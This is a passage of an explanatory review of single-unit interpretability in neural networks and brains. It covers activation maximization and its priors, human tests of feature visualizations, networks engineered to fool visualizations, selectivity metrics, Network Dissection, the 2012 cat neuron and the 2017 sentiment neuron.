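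This answer describes the unit completely. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by the activation of 5 gives the weights (3, 4), which determine the unit's response to every other input. The input (0.8, −0.6), for example, produces an activation of 0. Erhan and colleagues point out that units in the first layer of a network work this way, so their best inputs are pictures of their weights.

Deeper units receive signals that have already passed through functions such as the ReLU, so their gradient changes from one input to the next. The search can then stop at a local maximum, an input that activates the unit more than any close neighbor does but is not the best overall. Erhan and colleagues tested this on networks they trained on handwritten digits and on 12-pixel-wide patches of natural images. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting images and were surprised that most runs arrived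 at roughly the same pattern, with nearly equal activations. Some of the third-layer patterns for digits looked like pseudo-digits, and some of those for natural images looked like corners. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it was computed for.

When they moved to patches 20 pixels wide, different starting points no longer led to the same answer. They suspected that the method had worked so well because their images were simple.

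### Noise and image priors

On networks that classify full photographs, the plain search usually produces an image that no person can interpret. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes it as full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. The noise seems to come partly from the many layers that skip over pixels or pool them together, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The noise also resembles adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

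Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, the regularizer R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural, and search for the image that maximizes h(x) − R(x). Suppose a noisy image gives an activation of 30 and a penalty of 20, while a smoother one gives 25 and a penalty of 5. The smoother image scores higher, 20 to 10, even though it activates the unit less. If the researcher divides all penalties by ten, the noisy image scores higher, 28 to 24.5. The published picture is thus a compromise between the unit's response and the researcher's idea of what an image should look like.

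Some regularizers penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at each step, which also removes real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up.

The most elaborate option is a learned prior. Researchers first train a second network, the generator, to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They then search over those lists instead of over pixels, so every candidate looks more or less like a photograph. The results are often beautiful, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior. Suppose a unit responds to any pair of dark round patches. A generator that produces only whole animals will show an animal with two dark eyes, and a reader will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the unit detects animals.

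### Units with several facets

A second weakness, which a better prior does not fix, is that a single run may not show every kind of picture a unit responds to. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront photographed from the parking lot, though these pictures have almost nothing in common.

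A simplified example shows why one run can miss some of a unit's preferred inputs. Suppose the unit's activation is the larger of two scores, one for storefronts and one for produce, and a random starting image scores 0.3 as a storefront and 0.2 as produce. The run follows the gradient of the storefront score, so it ends with a storefront unless the produce score overtakes the other. If noise tends to score higher as a storefront, many random starts can end the same way. Nine runs that agree, as in the experiments of Erhan and colleagues, therefore do not show that the unit has only one kind of preferred input. In real networks the facets also mix, and earlier methods produced images with fragments of several facets and unnatural colors.

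Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the starting images. For an output unit, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of its class and used the network's activations in a late layer to arrange similar images close together. They divided the arrangement into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, and started one optimization run from each average. For the grocery store unit, the runs produced images of produce in several colors, a scene with a cashier and the outside of the shop. For the bell pepper unit, they produced images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. Nguyen and colleagues did the same for units in the middle of the network, starting from the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated each unit most, and found that units in higher layers were activated by more varied kinds of images than units in lower ones.

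This shows that one unit can respond to very different images. It does not show how many kinds of image the unit responds to, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters. The search for each image also starts from an average of photographs, so some of the image's resemblance to them comes from that starting point.

*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler remedy, computing several images at once and rewarding them for differing from one another. For one unit, the ordinary search produced an image with eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. The photographs that most excited the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues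 (2018) used the same principle to study invariance, the changes to an image that leave a unit's response the same. Sometimes the varied images have nothing in common that a person can name, as with the unit for cats, foxes and cars discussed in its own section below.

### Top-activating examples

The check with the spoon used an older and simpler method, in which researchers run a whole dataset through the network and look at the images that activate the unit most. These images contain no optimizer artifacts and can show several facets at once. Researchers can also look at images that activate the unit only moderately, whereas an optimized image shows only the extreme.

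The photographs that most activate a unit contain many things together, which is the problem Olah raised about dog heads. Erhan and colleagues had already complained that it is hard to work out which part of an image causes the response, and that it is unclear how many images to keep. Optimization should have the advantage here, because drawing the rest of a dog would not increase the activation of a unit that responds only to eyes.

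Top examples can also make a unit look far more selective than it is. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined units in the image classifier AlexNet, using the 721,536 training photographs that it classified correctly. One unit looked like a butterfly detector by two measures: 59 of its 60 top images showed Monarch butterflies, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But the set contained 1,241 Monarchs, so 95% of them fell below the top 60, and 72 did not activate the unit at all. The unit responds strongly to something that some Monarch pictures contain. A researcher who looks only at the top images can't tell how often a Monarch activates the unit strongly. Top-activating passages of text can mislead in the same way, as the descriptions of GPT-2's neurons below will show.

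For the same network, Gale and colleagues also used a learned prior to generate 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 units. They asked five or six participants per unit whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For the output units, each of which the designers had assigned to one class, participants said yes 71% of the time. For the hidden units tested, they said yes about 21% of the time, and fewer than 5% of these units got a yes from at least 80% of participants. Participants had to answer no if the images shared only a color, shape or texture, so a unit for fur would count as uninterpretable. The result therefore does not mean that the remaining units are meaningless.

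Even a clear image could suggest the wrong label for a unit. Participants agreed that the images for one hidden unit showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

### Testing whether the pictures help people

If a picture explains a unit, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. In each trial, participants studied some images that activated one feature map very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the map's activation range, and chose the one they thought would activate it more.

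With synthetic images in the style of *Feature Visualization*, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images are informative. But participants did better with natural photographs from ImageNet, the network's training dataset, which the team had included only as a baseline. With the photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and with more confidence. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, with 91% correct for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had chosen for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

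One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because researchers want to explain how networks respond to natural images. A more serious limit is that they made the task as easy as possible by picking test photographs from opposite extremes of activation, so their results provide little evidence about the moderate activations that make up most of a unit's behavior.

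Borowski's experiment also left open whether synthetic images are better at separating causes from things that merely occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should know that covering the dog's back barely lowers the activation.

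The experiment collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 people online and two of the researchers. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% of the time with natural images or mixtures of the two. They were right 60% of the time without any reference images, probably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background. Reference images of any kind thus improved accuracy by six to eight percentage points, and synthetic images had no measurable advantage, even though the task should have suited them best.

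### Networks that fool the method

These experiments tested ordinary networks, whose visualizations at least have some connection to the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the connection is missing. They wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. They took an existing donut unit D and feather unit F from InceptionV1 and added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for images from the optimization process. In simplified form, the new unit A is

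B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number, say 1,000. A photograph of a feather gives F = 40, D = 2 and E = 1. Then B is ReLU(2 − 1,000), which is 0, and C is 40, so A responds exactly as the feather unit does. Activation maximization begins with noise, for which E is 0. Now C is 0 and B equals D, so the gradient says only how to make the image more like a donut. The optimized image stays recognizable as synthetic at every step, so the switch never flips.

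Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer and shuffled all the visualizations. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a slightly different circuit, they produced a unit whose visualization is the Mona Lisa.

They also managed it without a classifier. In one layer of another network, a ResNet-50, they gave each of the 512 units an added component with a threshold so high that natural images do not activate it. Optimized images usually reach far higher activations than photographs, so they cross the threshold, and the added component then determines the picture. All 512 units had nearly identical visualizations after the change, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

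A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues consider this a proof of concept and do not claim that anyone does it. But the second trick works because optimized images drive units into a range that photographs never reach, and this happens in ordinary networks too. They therefore next tested an unmodified InceptionV1, comparing the activations in each layer for photographs of a class, for other photographs of the same class and for the synthetic image of that class's output unit. Through the first two thirds of the network, a synthetic cat image produced activations about as similar to those for real cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

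Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Explaining that is a higher standard than the one used in the experiments with people, where synthetic images raised accuracy from near chance to 82%. A synthetic image can produce mostly different activations from photographs of cats and still contain the pointed ear that matters to the unit. But the result does mean that we can't assume photographs take the same path through a network as a synthetic image.

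They also proved limits on what any such image can reveal. In their setting, each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, and a user knows a unit's best and worst inputs and the activation for each. Consider two linear units with two inputs, one with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.1 and 0.9. Both have the best input (1, 1), with an activation of 1, and the worst input (0, 0), with an activation of 0. The user cannot tell them apart, even though the input (1, 0) gives 0.9 for the first unit and 0.1 for the second. The length limit that Erhan and colleagues used would give these two units different best inputs, but only because the units are linear. For neural networks in general, the proof shows that for every unit there is another possible unit with the same best and worst inputs whose responses in between are so different that no method can reliably predict both. Of the functions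 listed in the paper, only constants and straight lines in one variable are always predictable.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualizations are reliable, but it does not show that trained units are usually as misleading as the worst case. A researcher who tests a visualization against other inputs also has more information than the theorem allows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. This is still roughly how it is used in research on image networks in 2026. It has played a smaller part in research on language models, because a word cannot be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers there rely mainly on the passages that activate a unit most strongly.

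### Back to the brain

Activation maximization suits the problem physiologists started with, finding a neuron's preferred stimulus, but nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron. In 2019 three groups found ways around this.

Ponce and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the firing rates. Their generator turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They first showed a macaque 40 random textures while recording from its inferior temporal cortex. For the next round, they kept the ten pictures that evoked the highest firing rates and made 30 new ones by combining and randomly altering the earlier pictures' lists. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

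They first tried the method on artificial units, where they could check the answer. Most of the evolved images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs, and for one unit the activation was about 1.4 times that of the best photograph. In the monkeys, they ran 46 experiments on single cells and small groups of cells. Firing for the evolved images changed significantly in 45 of them, with average gains between 25 and 84 spikes a second in different animals. Responses to the best evolved image and the best natural one differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved image produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

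The comparison depends on which natural images the team tried. A neuron's best picture among a few thousand photographs may be far from its best among all photographs, so the evolved image's advantage partly reflects how small the collection is. The comparison still improves on older practice, which often relied on a hand-picked collection alone.

For one cell, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape with a smaller pink region on top that contained dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, the same cell fired most for monkey torsos and faces. For another site, the search produced something that resembled a person in a mask and gown, and the photograph that drove the strongest response showed a familiar member of the animal-care staff in protective clothing. This was one of the few sites where a photograph did slightly better than the synthesized image, by 3.7% of the maximum rate. An experimenter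 could easily have called it a cell for that person, much like the Aniston cell.

Ponce and colleagues also tested whether a cell's evolved image predicts its response to photographs. They used AlexNet's activations to rank a large set of photographs by similarity to the evolved image, then showed the animal the nearest, middle and farthest ones. Cells fired most for the nearest photographs and least for the farthest. The test resembles the one Borowski and colleagues gave to people, except that a network makes the predictions.

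In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network in place of the real neurons so that they could still follow a gradient. They fitted the network to predict the responses of sites in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway. Then they computed images that would maximize a site's predicted response and showed them to the animal. The images drove sites to higher firing rates than natural images had. The team also tried to raise one site's activity while keeping its neighbors quiet, and achieved considerable independent control even over sites that respond to the same part of the visual field. A team member told MIT News that the model is useful for this "whether you understand how the model works or not". Driving a site successfully is good evidence that the model predicts its responses, but it doesn't show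 what the site contributes to the animal's perception.

Edgar Walker and colleagues used a similar stand-in for thousands of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex. Textbooks describe these cells' preferred stimulus as a patch of parallel stripes at one angle. Many of the computed images instead contained corners, checkerboards or curves, and they excited the cells more than the control images did.

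Stimuli synthesized for brains raise the same question about priors as visualizations of artificial units. Wang and Ponce (2026) tested this question directly in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* by running two searches at the same time on the same neurons. One search used a generator that makes textures without clear objects, and the other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of whole objects. They recorded 154 usable pairs of searches from two macaques.

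At one site in the inferior temporal cortex, the search with a texture generator ended with a brown curved surface, and the search with BigGAN ended with a bird-like creature standing on grass. The site fired about equally to both images. The second image alone would suggest a bird cell, but the two together suggest a response to a curved edge. The texture image shows this edge by itself, while in the BigGAN image it forms the neck of a bird, the rest of which came from the generator.

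Across all sites, the paired images shared local patches more often than images from different sites, but the difference was modest. Wang and Ponce mapped which regions of each image best accounted for a site's firing, and correlated the maps between the two images. The median correlation was 0.13 for images from the same site and about zero for images from different sites. Some sites may therefore respond to several unrelated things, which Wang and Ponce do not rule out.

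The choice of generator could also determine whether a search worked. In the primary visual cortex, all ten searches with the texture generator raised the firing rate significantly, but none of the ten with the object generator, BigGAN, did. In the inferior temporal cortex the two did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes in 106 attempts each. An experimenter who had used only BigGAN might have reported that cells in the primary visual cortex have no preferred image that a search can find.

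Wang and Ponce also looked at how firing changed as images moved toward the evolved one. Some tuning curves were bell-shaped and others were ramps that kept rising, depending on how close the search had come to the cell's preferred features. Chang and Tsao had found ramps when they varied faces along an axis, and took them as evidence that face cells act as coordinates. Some ramps may instead be one side of a bell whose peak lies outside the range of images tested.

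## The cat neuron of 2012

In 2012 researchers at Stanford University and Google presented a network that had learned from video frames without any labels. One of its units responded strongly to cats' faces, and another, the subject of most of the experiments, responded to human faces. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) write in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* that their approach was inspired by the conjecture that there are highly class-specific neurons, informally called "grandmother neurons". As evidence that such neurons may exist, they cite recordings of monkey cells selective for faces or hands, and recordings by Quian Quiroga and colleagues.

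Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn a unit selective for faces from unlabeled images alone. If so, they argued, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together because it has seen many of them, without supervision or reward. They were looking for a unit that responds to faces in general, which is a looser standard than a strict grandmother cell.

### Learning from unlabeled video

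The team trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from its internal activations. A penalty on activity pushed the network to use few units for each image. The network compared small regions with learned patterns, pooled neighboring results so that small shifts mattered less, and rescaled each output relative to its neighbors, then repeated these steps twice more. It had a billion weights and took three days to train on 1,000 machines.

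The training set consisted of 10 million images, each from a different YouTube video. A standard face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches that the team sampled from the set.

After training, the team looked for the unit that best separated faces from other images. They mixed 13,026 photographs of faces with 23,974 random images from ImageNet. For each unit, they tried 20 activation thresholds and counted every image above the threshold as a face. They reported the unit with the highest accuracy at any threshold. They repeated the procedure for human bodies and cat faces, using test sets with a similar share of positive examples, about 35%.

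| Test set | Always answering "no" | Best unit, untrained network | Best of 100,000 simple filters | Best unit, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

For the simple filters, the team took random patches from the training images and compared them directly with each test image. Training raised the best unit's accuracy by almost 15 percentage points for faces and almost 9 for cats, but the cat neuron still misclassified about one in four test images.

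In the most convincing control, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which the standard detector found a face and trained the network again. Accuracy on faces fell to 72.5% for the best unit in the new network, about the same as for the simple filters. The original unit therefore got much of its selectivity from the faces in the videos. It also still responded when the team shifted, resized or turned a small set of test faces, and activation maximization produced a face-like image.

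### The best unit on a favorable test

Le and colleagues chose the unit and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy. This can inflate the score, because the best of many units scores well partly by chance. The effect was probably small here. With 37,000 images, an accuracy of about 80% varies by chance by only around 0.2 points, and the same selection in the untrained network gained only 2.2 points over always answering "no".

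Finding the unit that best separates faces from other images does not show that the network has a unit dedicated to faces, because in any large network some unit will do this better than the rest. In addition, all the test faces came from one collection and all the other images from another, so a unit could gain some accuracy by responding to how the photographs were framed.

Accuracy on this test is also a poor guide to how the unit behaves on ordinary images, because 35% of the test images were faces. Suppose the unit fires on 10% of the images without faces. To reach 81.7% accuracy, it must then fire on about 66% of the faces, and 78% of the images that make it fire show a face. If these percentages stay the same for images with and without faces, but only 3% of images contain a face, then only 17% of the images that make the unit fire show one. Its accuracy is then 89%, which is worse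 than the 97% for always answering "no".

The problem is larger for a single class in ImageNet, which has about 1,300 training images per class and 1.28 million others. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, and that it fires on 80% of a class's images and 1% of the rest. Its class selectivity index is

(0.80 − 0.01) / (0.80 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98

The neuron fires on 1,040 images of the class and 12,800 others, so only about 7.5% of the images that make it fire belong to the class. For at least half to belong, it could fire on at most about one in 1,200 of the other images. The index does not reflect this because it does not account for how many images each average covers.

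The unit is still informative, because its firing raises the chance that an image belongs to the class from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13. It is not a reliable detector by itself, but a later layer could combine several such units into a reliable answer.

### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked at whole layers of units instead of the single best one. They compared two networks with the AlexNet design. One learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the other 2.4 million photographs into 205 scene categories, such as bedrooms and restaurants. The scene network received no labels for the objects in its photographs.

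They began with a procedure inspired by Tanaka's reduction method. They took photographs that the scene network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the segment whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedroom images, and a bookcase remained in 96% of the simplified bookstore images. This suggested that the network recognizes scenes largely by their objects.

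To label the units, Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated each unit most. They covered small patches of each image, measured how much the activation changed, and cut out the regions responsible. Crowdsourced workers named the theme that the 60 regions had in common, marked those that did not fit, and classified the theme as, for example, a texture, a part or an object. Zhou and colleagues called the share of fitting regions the unit's precision and kept units above 75%, about 60% of each layer.

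The scene network had more object detectors than the object network, although it received no object labels. Among the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different type of lamp. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was. The layer also had 115 units that did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues did not rule out that textures or parts also help the network.

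A precision of 75% is measured only on the top 60 images, so it can make a unit seem more selective than it is. The same is true of the butterfly unit's 59 out of 60.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' free descriptions with a fixed vocabulary. Its dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including colors, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

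1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labeled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labeled.

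The last step gives the intersection over union, or IoU. A unit whose marked pixels match the concept exactly scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best concept scored above 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, 150 pixels show lamps, and the two sets share 10. The IoU is 10 / 240, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though it misses 140 lamp pixels and 90 of the pixels it marks show something else. However, a mask covers only 0.5% of positions, so one placed at random would score at most about 0.005, an eighth of the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

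Human raters also judged the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For example, the method labeled one unit "crosswalk", and a person described it as "horizontal lines".

A unit's label can also change with further training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, continued training an object network on scenes and found that about 54% of the units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Later versions of network dissection use a separate network to label the pixels. *Neuron Interpretation* reports that removing one unit labeled "snow" reduced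 accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 points.

### Rotating the axes

Earlier researchers had reported that individual units in high layers were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If so, a "lamp unit" would be only one of countless directions that happen to match a concept, and there would be no reason to study individual units in particular.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's axes. If a layer has one unit for lamps and one for beds, a 45-degree rotation replaces them with two mixtures. One adds the two activations, so it rises for both lamps and beds. The other subtracts the bed activation from the lamp activation, so it rises for lamps and falls for beds. The new pair carries the same information, and a later layer could undo the rotation, but neither unit responds only to lamps.

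They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as individual units. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. In the later paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, and the number fell in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotated units, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation. A network can therefore perform about equally well with far fewer interpretable units.

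Comparisons between separately trained networks support the same conclusion. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks with different random starting weights, designs and training sets, and found that their units' axes matched better than chance. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found consistent axes across individual brains, across artificial networks, and between the two.

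In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual units match across 12 language models better than mixtures of units do. They paired each unit in one model with its most similar unit in another, then measured the correlation between the pairs on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own units and 0.25 after a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of units. The gap was small but appeared in every comparison. The best rotation they found gave a far better match than the models' own units. According to de Varda and colleagues, image networks and the sensory cortex come much closer to their best rotation. They add that a unit can match better than a random mixture and still respond to several unrelated things.

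### Several measures on the same units

By 2018 researchers were using precision, IoU and the class selectivity index to count selective units, and they were reaching different conclusions about what such units do. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, therefore applied several measures to the same 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, the class selectivity index averaged 0.49, but the most common class supplied an average of only 9.6% of the 100 images that activated a unit most. In the next two layers, the index averaged about 0.85, but the most common class supplied 12.1% and 15.4% of those images.

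The disagreement is clearest in individual units. The table uses figures from the 2020 paper by Gale and colleagues, who also described the butterfly unit discussed above.

| Unit in AlexNet | Class selectivity index | Share of top 100 images from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Layer fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Layer fc6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 1% |
| Layer fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 97% |
| Layer fc7, unit 0 | 0.81 | 14% |
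| Layer conv5, unit 0 | 0.55 | 77% |

In layer fc7, 1,487 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all units, the two measures correlated at 0.38. Unit 0 in fc7 is a real counterpart of the imaginary dog-and-truck unit. It scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan.

The index is 1 for any unit that responds only to images of one class, whether it responds to all of them or just one. It can be 0.06 for a unit that is highly active for everything but always slightly more active for one class, even though a threshold on the unit's activation separates that class perfectly.

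Gale and colleagues required a grandmother unit to be more active for every image of one class than for any other image, and they found no hidden unit that met this standard. The closest was unit 255 in fc7, but only 8% of Monarch butterfly images activated it more than every image from the other classes did. They also scored each unit at the threshold that best separated its class from the other images. The score was the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The best unit scored 0.91, again for Monarchs.

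They report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. Given how many of the photographs showed Monarchs, a score of 0.91 implies at most about 98%, but either way most of the images above the threshold were of something else, which is the base-rate problem from the ImageNet example. Even for the best unit by this measure, at least 96% of the images above its threshold belonged to other classes.

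A strict standard can also mislead. Only 8.4% of goldfinch photographs activated the AlexNet output unit trained to identify goldfinches more strongly than every photograph of anything else, measured before the network converted its outputs into probabilities. Yet almost all goldfinch photographs activated it more strongly than most other photographs did. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as an "object detector" is a question of terminology, but they would at least expect a detector to respond to most members of its class, and to respond to them more often than to anything else.

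They also retested units that Network Dissection had labeled as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. One unit in a scene network, with an IoU of 0.15, was active for 99% of the buses but also for 49% of the other photographs. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 were buses. In an object network, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none in its top 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, because it scores pixels rather than whole photographs, and a photograph labeled as something else may contain a bus. Fewer than one bus would be expected in the top 100 by chance, so the scene-network unit is strongly related to buses, but it is not a reliable detector.

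Perfectly selective units do exist in some small networks. Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to remember several words at once. They found units that responded more to every input with a particular letter than to any input without it. Such units did not appear when they trained the networks on one word at a time. They argue that remembering several items at once favors dedicated units, because patterns that share units would blend together. Gale and colleagues note that the difference from AlexNet could also come from size, since these networks were far smaller.

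Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways to score how well a label describes a unit. To illustrate the problem, they use a unit that fires for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If a researcher checks only the images that make it fire, "pet" and "animal" both fit perfectly. But the intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

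Oikarinen and colleagues then took correct labels and either randomly deleted half of the marks that show which inputs contain the concept, or added marks to inputs that do not. A useful score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed: the IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two measures that combine false alarms with misses. Checking only a unit's top inputs failed, as did the difference between mean activations, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues had used for the Aniston cell, also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a measure is reliable.

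## The sentiment neuron of 2017

Networks trained on text can also have selective units. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. Their best networks included LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells can hold a value over many characters. They colored the text by a cell's value and looked for patterns. One cell started high after each line break and fell slowly with every character, so its value tracked the length of the line. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or code comments. One quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although the error signal in training reached back only 100. Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable role. The team did not remove any cells or change their values, so the colored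 text shows what the cells follow but not how they affect the network's predictions.

### One unit among 4,096

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI found a cell for a more abstract property, sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

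To test what the network had learned, they ran it on each text, scaled the final values of all 4,096 units to between −1 and 1, and trained a simple classifier to predict from a weighted sum of these values whether the text was positive. On sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, above the previous record of 90.2%.

The classifier was trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of its weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. When Radford and colleagues looked at which units contributed most, one stood out. Its final values for full-length IMDB film reviews formed two clearly separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. They took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the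 network's information about sentiment.

The gap could also be small because many other units carry the same information. A sparse classifier tends to hide such copies because it is penalized for large weights. Suppose unit A is at +1 after positive reviews and −1 after negative ones, and unit B is at +0.8 and −0.8. To produce scores of +2 and −2, the classifier can put a weight of 2 on A or 2.5 on B. It uses A because that weight is smaller, and gives B a weight of zero, although B alone separates the reviews just as well.

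The network also captured sentiment less broadly than the unit's name implies. On 598,000 Yelp business reviews, the classifier that used all units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy improved very little after the first ten or so labeled examples. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the model performs worse the less a text resembles a review.

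### Writing reviews with the unit held fixed

The network can also write reviews by repeatedly predicting the next byte and taking that prediction as input. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1, it produced reviews praising a hammock and some well-fitting pants. At −1, it produced a complaint about a blank package that was "A waste of time and money."

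They printed five random samples for each setting. Three of the five negative reviews also contain praise, such as "Great little item", which they thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. The samples strongly suggest that the unit affects the writing, but they do not show how often fixing it produces the intended sentiment. The paper also does not compare them with reviews generated while a different unit was held fixed.

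### Deleting the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the classification with the original network's weights. They trained one classifier on all units, one on all units except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Film review sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Full-length IMDB reviews |
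|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowered performance by more than 0.66 points. Using it alone lowered performance by about three points on the three sets of short texts and by 0.82 points on the IMDB reviews, the set on which Radford and colleagues had based their conclusion.

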